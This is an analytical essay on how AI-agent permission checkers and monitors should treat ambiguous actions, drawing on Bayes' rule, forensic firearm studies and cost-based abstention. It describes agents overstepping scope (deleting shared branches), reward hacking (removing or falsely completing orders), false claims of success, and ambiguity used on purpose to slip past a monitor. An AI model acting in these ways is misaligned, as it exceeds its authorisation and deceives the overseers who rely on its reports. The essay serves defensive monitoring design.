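# Should oversight systems treat ambiguity itself as evidence of misbehaviour?

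## What a monitor does with cases it cannot classify

A monitor is a model, a rule or a person that judges whether actions are misbehaviour. Banks use monitors to check payments, and police officers act as monitors on the street. Software companies now use them to check AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands. Most actions are easy to judge. Whoever runs the monitor needs a rule for the rest, and it is hard to write one that stops wrongdoers without burdening everyone else.

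Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the automatic permission check in the company's coding agent, describes one such case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code. Local branches are stored on one person's machine, and remote branches on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the ones it wanted and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The deletion is hard to reverse and may destroy other people's work, which is a reason to stop the command, but the user did ask for branches to be removed, which is a reason to let it run. This case is ambiguous, meaning that the monitor cannot confidently classify the command as acceptable or unacceptable with the evidence it has.

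### From an action to a verdict

In a simple design, the monitor takes in the user's request, the proposed command and some context, and produces a score, say from 0 for plainly innocent to 1 for plain misbehaviour. The operator sets two thresholds. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, an action that scores 0.1 passes, one that scores 0.9 is flagged, and the branch deletion, which might score 0.5, falls into the ambiguous band between the thresholds. Many deployed monitors offer only "allow" and "block", so the operator decides in advance how unclear cases are treated by choosing where to set the single threshold.

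That choice can determine whether out-of-bounds actions go ahead. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what three coding agents tried to do on operations tasks and resubmitted the actions to the agents' permission checkers. The checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rates how well the request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run, with the user's limits spelled out, it rated 30 out-of-bounds actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. The checker had detected the problem, but its treatment of middling cases let those actions through.

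A monitor can flag or block an innocent case as misbehaviour (a false positive) or let misbehaviour through (a miss, or false negative). The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags or blocks. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary commands from its staff's sessions, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The miss rate is rough because the sample is so small.

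What such rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misbehaviour before the monitor has looked. Take an invented deployment with 100,000 checked agent actions a day, of which 10 are misbehaviour: a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At Anthropic's error rates the monitor would catch about eight of the ten and block about 400 innocent actions alongside them. Real base rates are hard to come by, but misbehaviour does seem to be rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, with about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests. (Alerts leave out whatever the monitor missed, so they cannot fix the base rate by themselves.)

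### Where the ambiguity comes from

A monitor may be unable to classify a case because it lacks facts, because the rule is vague about borderline cases, or because the user never made clear what was allowed. The branch deletion has all three problems. The monitor may not know who created the branches, "old" has no cut-off, and "branches" could mean the local ones or all of them.

Ambiguity caused by missing facts is the easiest kind to resolve. Suppose an agent cancels a computing job by its number. The job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier query, which some checkers never receive. The checkers that Yang and colleagues tested under a common procedure missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when the user's limits were spelled out but those outputs were withheld, compared with 4% when the outputs were supplied. Operators sometimes withhold such information on purpose. Anthropic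 withheld tool outputs from its check because they can contain hostile instructions, and accepted that the check then cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The company has since filled some of the gaps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

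More information doesn't help when the rule itself is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question has an answer but the means of finding it fall short, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete. For example, nobody can discover how many days without a change make a branch old. A team can set the threshold at 90 days, and probably should, but it has then made a new rule rather than found out what "old" already meant. Official policies can be vague too. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex checker, lists destructive actions with "significant risk" of irreversible damage among the things to block, and some risks will be borderline significant.

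Test sets tend to leave out ambiguous cases. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect permissions, pairs a clearly legitimate version of each request with a clearly illegitimate one. Pairs that someone could defend either way were rewritten or discarded. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it makes a high score little evidence of how a monitor handles ambiguous cases.

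Unclear authorisation differs from vagueness because someone can usually settle it with one reply. The user knows, or can decide when asked, whether the remote branches were meant to be deleted. There is good evidence that unclear authorisation also differs from missing facts. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues collected, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Giving the checkers more facts about the targets barely changed the overall miss rate (59% against 58%). Adding one sentence on the permitted scope to the request cut the miss rate to 9% and wrongful blocks from 25% to 9%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a hurried user's instructions will be. Still, a checker that has been told who owns a branch may be unable to classify its deletion if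 nobody has said whether other people's branches are off limits.

### Accidental and chosen ambiguity

Most of the recorded unclear cases look accidental rather than deliberate. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 harmless instructions for routine operations, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how precisely each instruction named its target. When the instruction identified a unique object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the loosest wording, such as "the old one", that fell to 9%, and in three quarters of the runs where the agent acted, it changed something it should have left alone. The agents picked a plausible object and went ahead, which doesn't require deceit. The models were modest by late-2026 standards.

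People do choose to be unclear, though, when it benefits them. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) analyses a driver who has run a red light and wonders whether to bribe the officer. If he offers a bribe openly, a corrupt officer will let him go but an honest one will arrest him. A veiled offer ("maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here") still works on the corrupt officer, while the honest officer, who could not prove bribery in court, just writes the ticket. The veiled offer works because an honest officer needs more certainty to make an arrest than a corrupt one needs to take the money.

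An AI agent with something to hide could exploit the openings above by phrasing a command so that its target does not show, staying just inside a vague limit, or waiting for a loosely worded request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, concede that a model strategically hiding its intent may produce a request that looks benign to OpenAI's checker. Anthropic lists misaligned goals among the possible causes of dangerous actions, but it reported that it did not see them in practice and tuned its check for overeager help and honest mistakes. A monitor generally cannot tell an accident from a choice based on a single ambiguous action.

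### Evidence, precaution and accusation

People often confuse three meanings of "treating ambiguity as evidence of misbehaviour". A monitor can raise its estimate of the probability that something is wrong. It can take a precaution, which limits possible harm without a finding of fault, such as pausing a deletion. Or it can make an accusation, which records or punishes fault.

American law on police stops separates grounds for investigating someone from grounds for arresting them. In 1995 a man named Wardlow, holding an opaque bag in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing, looked towards a convoy of police cars and ran. Officers stopped him and found a gun. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), held that unprovoked flight is "not necessarily indicative of wrongdoing, but it is certainly suggestive of such". Together with the location, it justified a brief stop to resolve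 the ambiguity, but not an arrest. If officers learn nothing during such a stop that amounts to probable cause, they must let the person go. Four justices dissented in part. They agreed that flight can be suspicious, but noted that people also run to catch a bus or get out of the rain, and did not think the officer's brief testimony supported even the stop. They also recalled the court's earlier warning that even a limited search can be frightening and humiliating, which means that a precaution can itself do harm.

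An ambiguous verdict can count as evidence of misbehaviour without justifying a finding of fault. Suppose that in the deployment with 10 bad actions in 100,000, an ambiguous verdict makes misbehaviour twenty times as probable, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. That may well be enough to hold an irreversible deletion until the user answers a question. But if the operator recorded a finding of fault for every ambiguous verdict, about 499 of every 500 findings would be false.

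A precaution may not require greater suspicion of the agent. Anthropic's stated reasons for blocking the branch deletion are that the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant something else. None of these concerns the agent's motives. Similarly, when Codex's checker runs out of time, the action does not go ahead, but OpenAI has the system tell the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

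Operators who don't separate unclassifiable cases from violations can misread their own logs. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested a small model as a permission checker and found that it stopped all 80 forbidden requests. Only 22 of those were correct denials. The system blocked the other 58 by default because the model's reply was unusable. The same setup also stopped 70 of 80 lawful requests. Anyone who treated that log as a list of offences would be accusing people because of formatting errors.

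### Leniency and flooding

A monitor that passes ambiguous cases also passes real overreach. Given the original, loosely worded requests, the three checkers that Yang and colleagues studied approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. All of these actions arose from harmless requests. An agent or person who tried to exploit the leniency would presumably get out-of-scope actions approved at least as often.

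Blocking everything unclear has the opposite problem of stopping authorised actions, as the same experiments showed by accident. The researchers swapped the model inside Claude Code's checker for a stronger one, which refused to answer all 197 queries that reached the checker's second, more careful stage. Claude Code blocks an action when the checker gives no verdict, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrongful blocks in a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. People don't tolerate this for long. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who, tired of approval requests, switched to a mode with no enforced limits or wrote rules that allow any command beginning with the word "python". At Anthropic, a 2026 count found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

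One argument for counting ambiguity against the watched party is about incentives. Once a wrongdoer learns that unclear actions pass, being unclear becomes the easiest way past the monitor, and misbehaviour will shift toward unclear actions even if those actions used to be innocent. The watched party can also often clear things up easily. The agent could have shown the user its list of branches and asked before deleting any. If the monitor wrongly blocks a deletion, the agent has to try again, whereas a completed deletion may destroy weeks of a colleague's work.

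The opposing argument starts with the user, who in the best measurements so far caused most of the ambiguity by leaving the limits unstated. Counting that ambiguity against the agent blames it for the user's omission. Misbehaviour is also so rare that even a strongly suspicious sign leaves nearly all ambiguous cases innocent. If the monitor flags them all, users miss the few flags that matter and turn the monitor off, which helps a misbehaving agent more than leniency would. The honest officer in the bribery example is right to hold back, because innocent drivers use the same words as drivers who are offering a bribe.

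Much of this dispute depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often an ambiguous verdict occurs when there is misbehaviour as when there is none. An operator can try to measure this ratio, but the argument from incentives implies that it may change once wrongdoers know how the operator uses it.

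## Estimate how much an ambiguous verdict reveals

The likelihood ratio of an ambiguous verdict determines how far, and in which direction, an operator should move from the base rate on seeing one. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let M stand for misbehaviour, I for innocent conduct and A for an ambiguous verdict. The probability that an ambiguous case is misbehaviour is then

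P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) ÷ P(A)

Here P(A | M) is the share of misbehaving actions that get an ambiguous verdict, P(M) is the base rate, and P(A) is the share of all actions that get an ambiguous verdict. Putting I in place of M gives the probability that the case is innocent. Dividing the equation for misbehaviour by the one for innocence cancels P(A):

P(M | A) ÷ P(I | A) = [P(M) ÷ P(I)] × [P(A | M) ÷ P(A | I)]

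In words, the odds of misbehaviour after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1 in 5.)

### A worked example

Take the invented deployment again, with 100,000 checked actions a day and 10 of them misbehaviour, and give its monitor an ambiguous band. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of misbehaving actions, finds 30% ambiguous and passes 10%. For innocent actions the shares are 0.1%, 2% and 97.9%. A typical day then looks like this:

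| Verdict | Misbehaving actions (of 10) | Innocent actions (of 99,990) | Likelihood ratio | Share that is misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 100 | 600 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous | 3 | 2,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Passed | 1 | 97,890 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

The ratio for an ambiguous verdict is 30% divided by 2%, or 15, so the odds of misbehaviour rise from about 1:10,000 to about 1:667. An ambiguous action is therefore far more likely to be misbehaviour than an average one, but only 3 of the day's 2,003 ambiguous actions are misbehaviour. People who disagree about ambiguity may be looking at different columns of this table.

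A score in the middle of the monitor's scale is therefore a poor guide to the probability of misbehaviour. In this deployment, an action that scores 0.5 is almost certainly innocent.

The same likelihood ratio implies a higher probability of misbehaviour where misbehaviour is more common. With a base rate of 1 in 100, a ratio of 15 makes an ambiguous case 13% likely to be misbehaviour, and with a base rate of 1 in 10 it makes misbehaviour more likely than not. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which comparing a bullet with a gun yields a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If any of 100,000 guns could have fired the bullet, the odds that this one did are still only about 1 to 10. If only four guns could have fired it, the same comparison would put the odds in the thousands to one. An operator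 who buys a monitor with measured likelihood ratios therefore still has to supply the base rate.

### When ambiguity points to innocence

The ratio can also be below 1. Suppose misbehaviour became so blatant that the monitor flagged 90% of it, passed 9% and found 1% ambiguous. The monitor would still find 2% of innocent actions ambiguous. The ratio would then be 0.5, and an ambiguous verdict would halve the probability of misbehaviour, to about 1 in 20,000. An operator who held up every ambiguous action would be holding up actions that were safer than average, though still riskier than the ones the monitor passed.

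Researchers have measured this in forensic firearm comparison. A gun leaves microscopic marks on the cartridge cases it ejects. An examiner compares a case from a crime scene with cases from a suspect's gun and reports an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. A same-source pair corresponds to misbehaviour here because it incriminates the suspect.

In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) sent 228 American examiners pairs of cartridge cases whose true source the researchers knew, and got back 1,811 comparisons. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of pairs from the same gun and 35.9% of pairs from different guns. The likelihood ratio for same gun versus different guns is therefore 0.18, which means an inconclusive answer multiplies the odds that the suspect's gun is not the source by about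 5.5. Guyll and colleagues warn that laypeople may think such an answer is worthless when it actually favours the accused, and they want prosecutors to disclose it to the defence.

The lopsidedness probably has a lot to do with the rules examiners follow, though agreement may also be easier to see than disagreement. If two sets of marks agree closely enough, examiners infer that one gun made both. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because wear, debris or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks. Some laboratories forbid eliminations based on these fine marks alone, however much they differ. In Guyll and colleagues' sample, 18% of examiners never made an elimination. They called every different-source pair inconclusive and every same-source pair an identification, so their "inconclusive" in effect meant "different". A company that instructs its monitor never to declare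 an action safe without full proof would change the meaning of "ambiguous" in the same way.

The reason for the ambiguity matters too. Examiners can choose among three kinds of inconclusive answer, and Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, counted them separately. Their study, from the FBI Laboratory, covered 173 examiners and 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons. Dividing the rate for matching pairs by the rate for non-matching pairs gives these ratios:

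| Reason for the inconclusive answer | Bullets: matching, non-matching | Ratio | Cartridge cases: matching, non-matching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agreement, too little to identify | 9.0%, 9.4% | 0.96 | 12.5%, 6.2% | 2.0 |
| No clear agreement or disagreement | 8.9%, 29.8% | 0.30 | 9.9%, 22.5% | 0.44 |
| Some disagreement, too little to eliminate | 2.6%, 26.2% | 0.10 | 1.5%, 21.9% | 0.07 |

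Taken together, the inconclusive answers on cartridge cases have a ratio of 0.47 and favour the suspect. But an inconclusive answer is mild evidence against the suspect if the examiner saw some agreement, and fairly strong evidence in the suspect's favour if the examiner saw some disagreement. An AI monitor that outputs only "unclear" loses this kind of information. For example, an action that resembles a known attack with one element missing probably has a different ratio from an action whose log is incomplete.

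Recording the reason doesn't settle everything, because the same answer, given for the same reason, can favour opposite conclusions. Guyll and colleagues used two models of pistol. For the Beretta, whose marks are harder to compare, "some agreement" came up 36 times for same-source pairs and 11 times for different-source pairs. For the HiPoint, the counts were 2 and 16.

### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

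Forensic researchers have argued since about 2019 over how to score inconclusive answers. American judges consider a technique's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert testimony, and the scoring can change that rate greatly. In Guyll and colleagues' data, examiners wrongly identified 5 of 900 different-source pairs as coming from the same source and were inconclusive on 323. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives an error rate of 0.9% on these pairs. Including them in the total without counting them as errors gives 0.6%. According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), studies often use this method when first published. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error gives 36%.

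Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, hold that an inconclusive answer can be correct, but is incorrect if the marks were good enough to support a conclusion. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, decide which pairs were really inconclusive. Scurich has also objected to treating inconclusive answers as "a pass". *The Neglected Error* (2024) explains that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" instead of "elimination" can never wrongly eliminate the right gun, so the measured miss rate falls without any gain in skill.

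*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), a review of the dispute from the US standards institute NIST, reports the opposing view of Arkes and Koehler. They argue that an inconclusive answer means the evidence is insufficient. It makes no claim about which gun fired the shot, so it cannot be wrong about that. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) compares several ways of scoring the answers, including one that treats them as eliminations. It also finds that inconclusive rates differ starkly between regions with different norms for training and reporting, which suggests that convention accounts for some of the ambiguity.

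Dror and Scurich's panel would often have trouble agreeing. In the FBI data that Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed, 52 examiners judged one matching pair of bullets. Thirty called it an identification, 20 called it inconclusive and two called it an elimination. It's hard to see which of the first two answers a consensus should call mistaken, and even a confident panel could be wrong about whether the bullets came from the same gun. Still, Dror and Scurich are right that leaving inconclusive answers unscored rewards evasion. Swofford and colleagues imagine a method that always returns "inconclusive", which would be useless even though it would have no false positives and no misses.

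They propose publishing the full table, which shows how often each answer occurs for each true state, and asking separately whether the examiner followed the procedure. They illustrate this with two invented methods, each with error rates of 1%. The first gives inconclusive answers for 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, and the second does the reverse. An inconclusive answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 under the first method and 4 under the second, which nobody could tell from the error rates. An operator choosing a monitor should ask for the same table, because a vendor who quotes only false positives and misses leaves out the figures needed to interpret an ambiguous verdict.

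### Honest failure as the hardest innocent case

In the likelihood ratio, the probability that innocent conduct gets an ambiguous verdict is an average over many kinds of conduct. Most innocent agent actions are routine and easy to recognise as innocent. Honest failures are harder to judge, because an agent that tries to do the task and gets it wrong leaves a record much like the one that cheating leaves.

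Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test around this problem. An agent had to reconcile orders with their delivery records, and it could see its score, which was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

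Three scripted runs from the study show why honest failure is hard to classify. In each, the agent scored 100% after getting only half of its six orders right. The first agent was honest and recorded all six orders from real evidence, but made mistakes in three. The second finished three orders and marked all six complete. The third finished three and removed the rest from the list. The honest agent's final report overstated its accuracy, while the third agent's report was literally true, so a monitor that read only the reports would have more reason to suspect the honest agent.

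Kezendirane labelled the runs by replaying each recorded action in a fresh copy of the simulator and checking whether the agent had used one of the two tricks. A further check undid the trick in the final state and recalculated the score, to find out whether the trick had raised it. These labels describe behaviour and can't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Among 60 unscripted runs by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, there were 14 exploit attempts, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. (The other two runs involved a different trick.) The monitors had to give a suspicion score, and a score above 0.5 counted as a flag:

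| Monitor | Exploit attempts flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the small monitor's instructions reduced misses only by increasing false alarms. With the prompt that caught nearly every exploit, a flag was 1.6 times as likely for an exploit as for an honest failure, which made it barely useful as evidence. For Gemini, a more capable Google model, the ratio was about 22. The fixed rules did best, but they were written to detect exactly the two tricks the researcher was looking for.

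A weak monitor seems prone to flagging ordinary work in general, and somewhat more so when the work went badly. In a follow-up with a different agent, the small monitor flagged 48% of 162 honest failures under the prompt listing the tricks, but also 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress, so they had no inflated score to prompt a flag.

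Honest failures can also change what an ambiguous verdict means in the running example. Suppose 5% of innocent actions are honest failures and the monitor finds 30% of these ambiguous. Honest failures then account for 1,500 of the 2,000 innocent ambiguous cases. If the monitor also finds 30% of misbehaviour ambiguous, the likelihood ratio is 1 for actions that have plainly gone wrong, so the verdict is not evidence either way. For all other actions, the ratio is about 57. The overall ratio of 15 describes neither group well, so an operator who can tell which tasks failed should calculate the ratio separately for each group.

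A monitor can also get the order backwards. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, where an agent claims, whether by mistake or dishonestly, to have finished a task that it hasn't. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message and got 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 cases too ambiguous to label. A manual check of 200 labels from the two clear groups agreed with 91.5% of them.

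Advani then asked language models to judge whether the agent had completed the task. Given one false success and one honest failure, the judges gave the false success the higher failure score only 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge and the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The judges seem to have taken confident language as a sign of completion, so agents that admitted failure looked worse than agents that hid it. They were asked about completion, not misbehaviour, and they were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the current ones. But an operator who treated "this task looks unfinished" as grounds for suspicion would be penalising agents for admitting failure.

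When each method in the same study could flag 10% of conversations, a simple classifier based on word patterns found 72% of false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The base rate also varied, with false successes making up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Both numbers in Bayes' rule therefore need to be measured in the setting where the monitor will work.

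### Estimating the ratio from labelled cases

To estimate the ratio, an operator needs a set of misbehaving cases and a set of innocent ones, with labels that don't come from the monitor. The operator can get these by replaying actions or by setting up the cases, as the firearm researchers did. Cases that are hard to label, like Advani's 361, are probably the most likely to puzzle the monitor, and an estimate that leaves them out applies only to clear cases.

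The operator then runs the monitor on both sets and counts. If *a* of *m* misbehaving cases and *b* of *n* innocent cases come back ambiguous, the estimated ratio is (*a*/*m*) ÷ (*b*/*n*). For an approximate 95% interval, divide and multiply this estimate by e^(1.96*s*), where

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

With one day of perfectly labelled data from the running example, *a* is 3, *m* is 10, *b* is 2,000 and *n* is 99,990. The estimate is 15, with an interval from about 6 to 39. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only three ambiguous misbehaving actions, so labelling more innocent actions would barely narrow the interval. After 100 days, with 300 ambiguous cases among 1,000 misbehaving actions, the interval would shrink to between 13.6 and 16.5, but someone would have had to find those 1,000 actions among 10 million.

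Methods that require less labelling are also limited by how rare misbehaviour is. A random sample of 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Sampling only ambiguous cases is more efficient, but a sample of 200 would still contain no misbehaviour about three times in four, and that result is compatible with a share of misbehaviour as high as 1.5%, ten times the true figure. Labelling every action the monitor flagged or found ambiguous misses the misbehaviour it passed. If the monitor had passed 21 bad actions instead of one, the true ratio would be 5, but an operator who labelled only the flagged and ambiguous actions would calculate about 17.

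Kezendirane ran into this problem even in a purpose-built test. The follow-up study's 288 submitted runs included only four exploit attempts and one honest failure with an inflated score. The planned comparison between the two rested on four pairs, and Kezendirane reports it as uninformative. The original study had only 14 attempts. Applying the formula to Gemini's flags, 9 of 14 against 1 of 35, gives an interval from roughly 3 to 160 around the estimate of 22. The HiPoint comparisons in Guyll and colleagues' study produced only three inconclusive answers for same-source pairs, so the factor by which such an answer favoured a different gun could be anywhere from 17 to over 1,000.

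The usual remedy is to plant misbehaviour. This is legitimate in principle, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many bad cases the test contains. About half of Guyll and colleagues' pairs were same-source, whatever the share in real casework. But the planted cases have to resemble the real ones. Gemini caught all 10 of Kezendirane's scripted exploits but only 9 of the 14 that an agent attempted unprompted. The numbers are too small to prove that scripted cases are easier to catch, but an operator should expect them to be. Gemini also flagged none of 25 scripted runs in which the agent added orders to its list to raise the score, a trick that no prompt had named. It usually described the agent's actions correctly and then excused them. A ratio measured on familiar misbehaviour may not hold for new kinds, or for agents that have learned to be unclear on purpose.

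The interval formula also assumes that cases are independent, and often they aren't. Some firearm examiners answered "inconclusive" often and others almost never, so Guyll and colleagues used a method that resamples examiners as well as individual answers. Agents and users vary in the same way. If one malfunctioning agent takes all ten of a day's bad actions, those actions are closer to one observation than to ten.

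## Decide when the monitor should decline to judge

Even knowing that 0.15% of ambiguous actions are misbehaviour, we have to decide what the monitor should do with them. It could pass them, block them or abstain, which means giving no verdict and leaving the decision to someone else. Abstaining prevents some mistakes but takes up reviewers' time. In a 1957 paper on character recognition and a second paper in 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worth that time.

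### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention a penalty of *c*. If the probability of misbehaviour is *p*, the monitor's better guess is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The monitor should abstain when that probability of error exceeds *c*, meaning when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2. The monitor then decides only if *p* is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and it doesn't matter whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that *c* has to be below 0.5, because deciding by coin toss carries an average penalty of 0.5.

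Abstention has diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow showed that the rate at which extra abstentions remove errors equals the threshold, meaning the chance of error above which the monitor abstains. With a 20% threshold, abstaining on another 100 cases prevents about 20 errors, but with a 5% threshold it prevents only about five.

Researchers now call this approach selective classification. Following a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, they judge it by two numbers. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier decides and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, usually its error rate. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage.

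The table below traces such a curve for ten invented cases. The monitor calls a case misbehaviour if its estimate of *p* is above 0.5, and its confidence is the probability it gives to its verdict. The last two columns show the result if the monitor judges the case in that row and every case above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Case | Estimate of *p* | Confidence | Truth | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
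|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Innocent | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Misbehaviour | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Innocent | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.92 | Innocent | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Innocent | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Innocent | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Misbehaviour | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Misbehaviour | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
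| 9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Innocent | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Innocent | Right | 100% | 30% |

A monitor that decides every case makes three mistakes, for a total penalty of 3. With *c* = 0.2, it abstains on cases 8, 9 and 10 and makes one mistake, for a total penalty of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The remaining mistake, on case 5, is harder to remove because the monitor is confident about it. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would mean abstaining on six of the ten cases. If the three mistakes had had the lowest confidence scores, the selective risk at 70% coverage would have been zero.

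### Setting the band from costs

Chow's simple version gives both kinds of mistake the same cost, which rarely suits a monitor. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of blocking an innocent action and *R* the cost of a review. Passing an action then costs *pM* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. A reviewer who is always right costs *R*. Review is cheaper than passing when *R* < *pM*, and cheaper than blocking when *R* < (1 − *p*)*F*. It is therefore the best option when

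*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*

With *M* = *F* = 1 and *R* = *c*, this is Chow's rule again. If *R* is so large that *R*/*M* is greater than 1 − *R*/*F*, there is no such range and the monitor should decide every case itself.

In the running example, 3 of 2,003 ambiguous actions are misbehaviour. If each review costs $5, finding one of the three costs about $3,300, so reviewing ambiguous actions is better than letting them pass only if a miss costs more than that. If a wrongful block costs less than about $5, perhaps because the agent just tries another way, the operator should block ambiguous actions without review. The $3,300 figure depends heavily on the base rate, and would fall to about $340 if 1 in 1,000 of all actions were misbehaviour.

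A single band for all actions therefore makes little sense. Deleting a shared branch could easily destroy more than $3,300 worth of work, while renaming a temporary file almost never will. The same ambiguous score can justify reviewing the deletion but allowing the renaming.

The cost-based band also needn't match the scores that look ambiguous. Suppose a miss costs $10,000 and a wrongful block $20. Review is then worth its price for any action with a probability of misbehaviour between 0.05% and 75%. That includes the actions this monitor flags, of which only 5.7% are misbehaviour. The daily costs of each policy are:

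| Monitor's verdict | Pass all | Block all | Review all, perfect reviewer | Review all, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (106 actions) | $60,000 | $2,000 | $530 | $18,630 |
| Ambiguous (2,003) | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,015 | $21,015 |
| Passed (97,891) | $10,000 | $1,957,800 | $489,455 | $590,345 |

All this assumes the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The usual alternative is to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep those with the lowest total cost.

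*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake for language models that moderate online content. It bases the first on the reviewer's time and the second on the customers a mistake would drive away, and estimates that a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth using only when the model's verdict is more likely wrong than right. Missing misbehaviour by an agent with access to a company's servers might cost thousands of times as much as a review, so operators shouldn't copy thresholds from content moderation.

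### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer misses a share *m* of misbehaviour and wrongly blocks a share *f* of innocent actions. The average cost of sending an action to review becomes

*R* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

The last column of the table above assumes a reviewer who misses 30% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of innocent ones. Review is still the cheapest option for ambiguous actions, but a miss now has to cost about $5,700, up from $3,300, before review is cheaper than letting them pass. For flagged actions, automatic blocking is now much cheaper, because the reviewer would let through about two of the six bad actions a day, at $10,000 each, to avoid blocking 100 innocent ones at $20 each. Review is now best only when the probability that an action is bad is between roughly 0.09% and 0.46%, compared with 0.05% to 75% before. An operator with unreliable reviewers and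 expensive misses should therefore be wary of letting reviewers overrule the monitor's flags.

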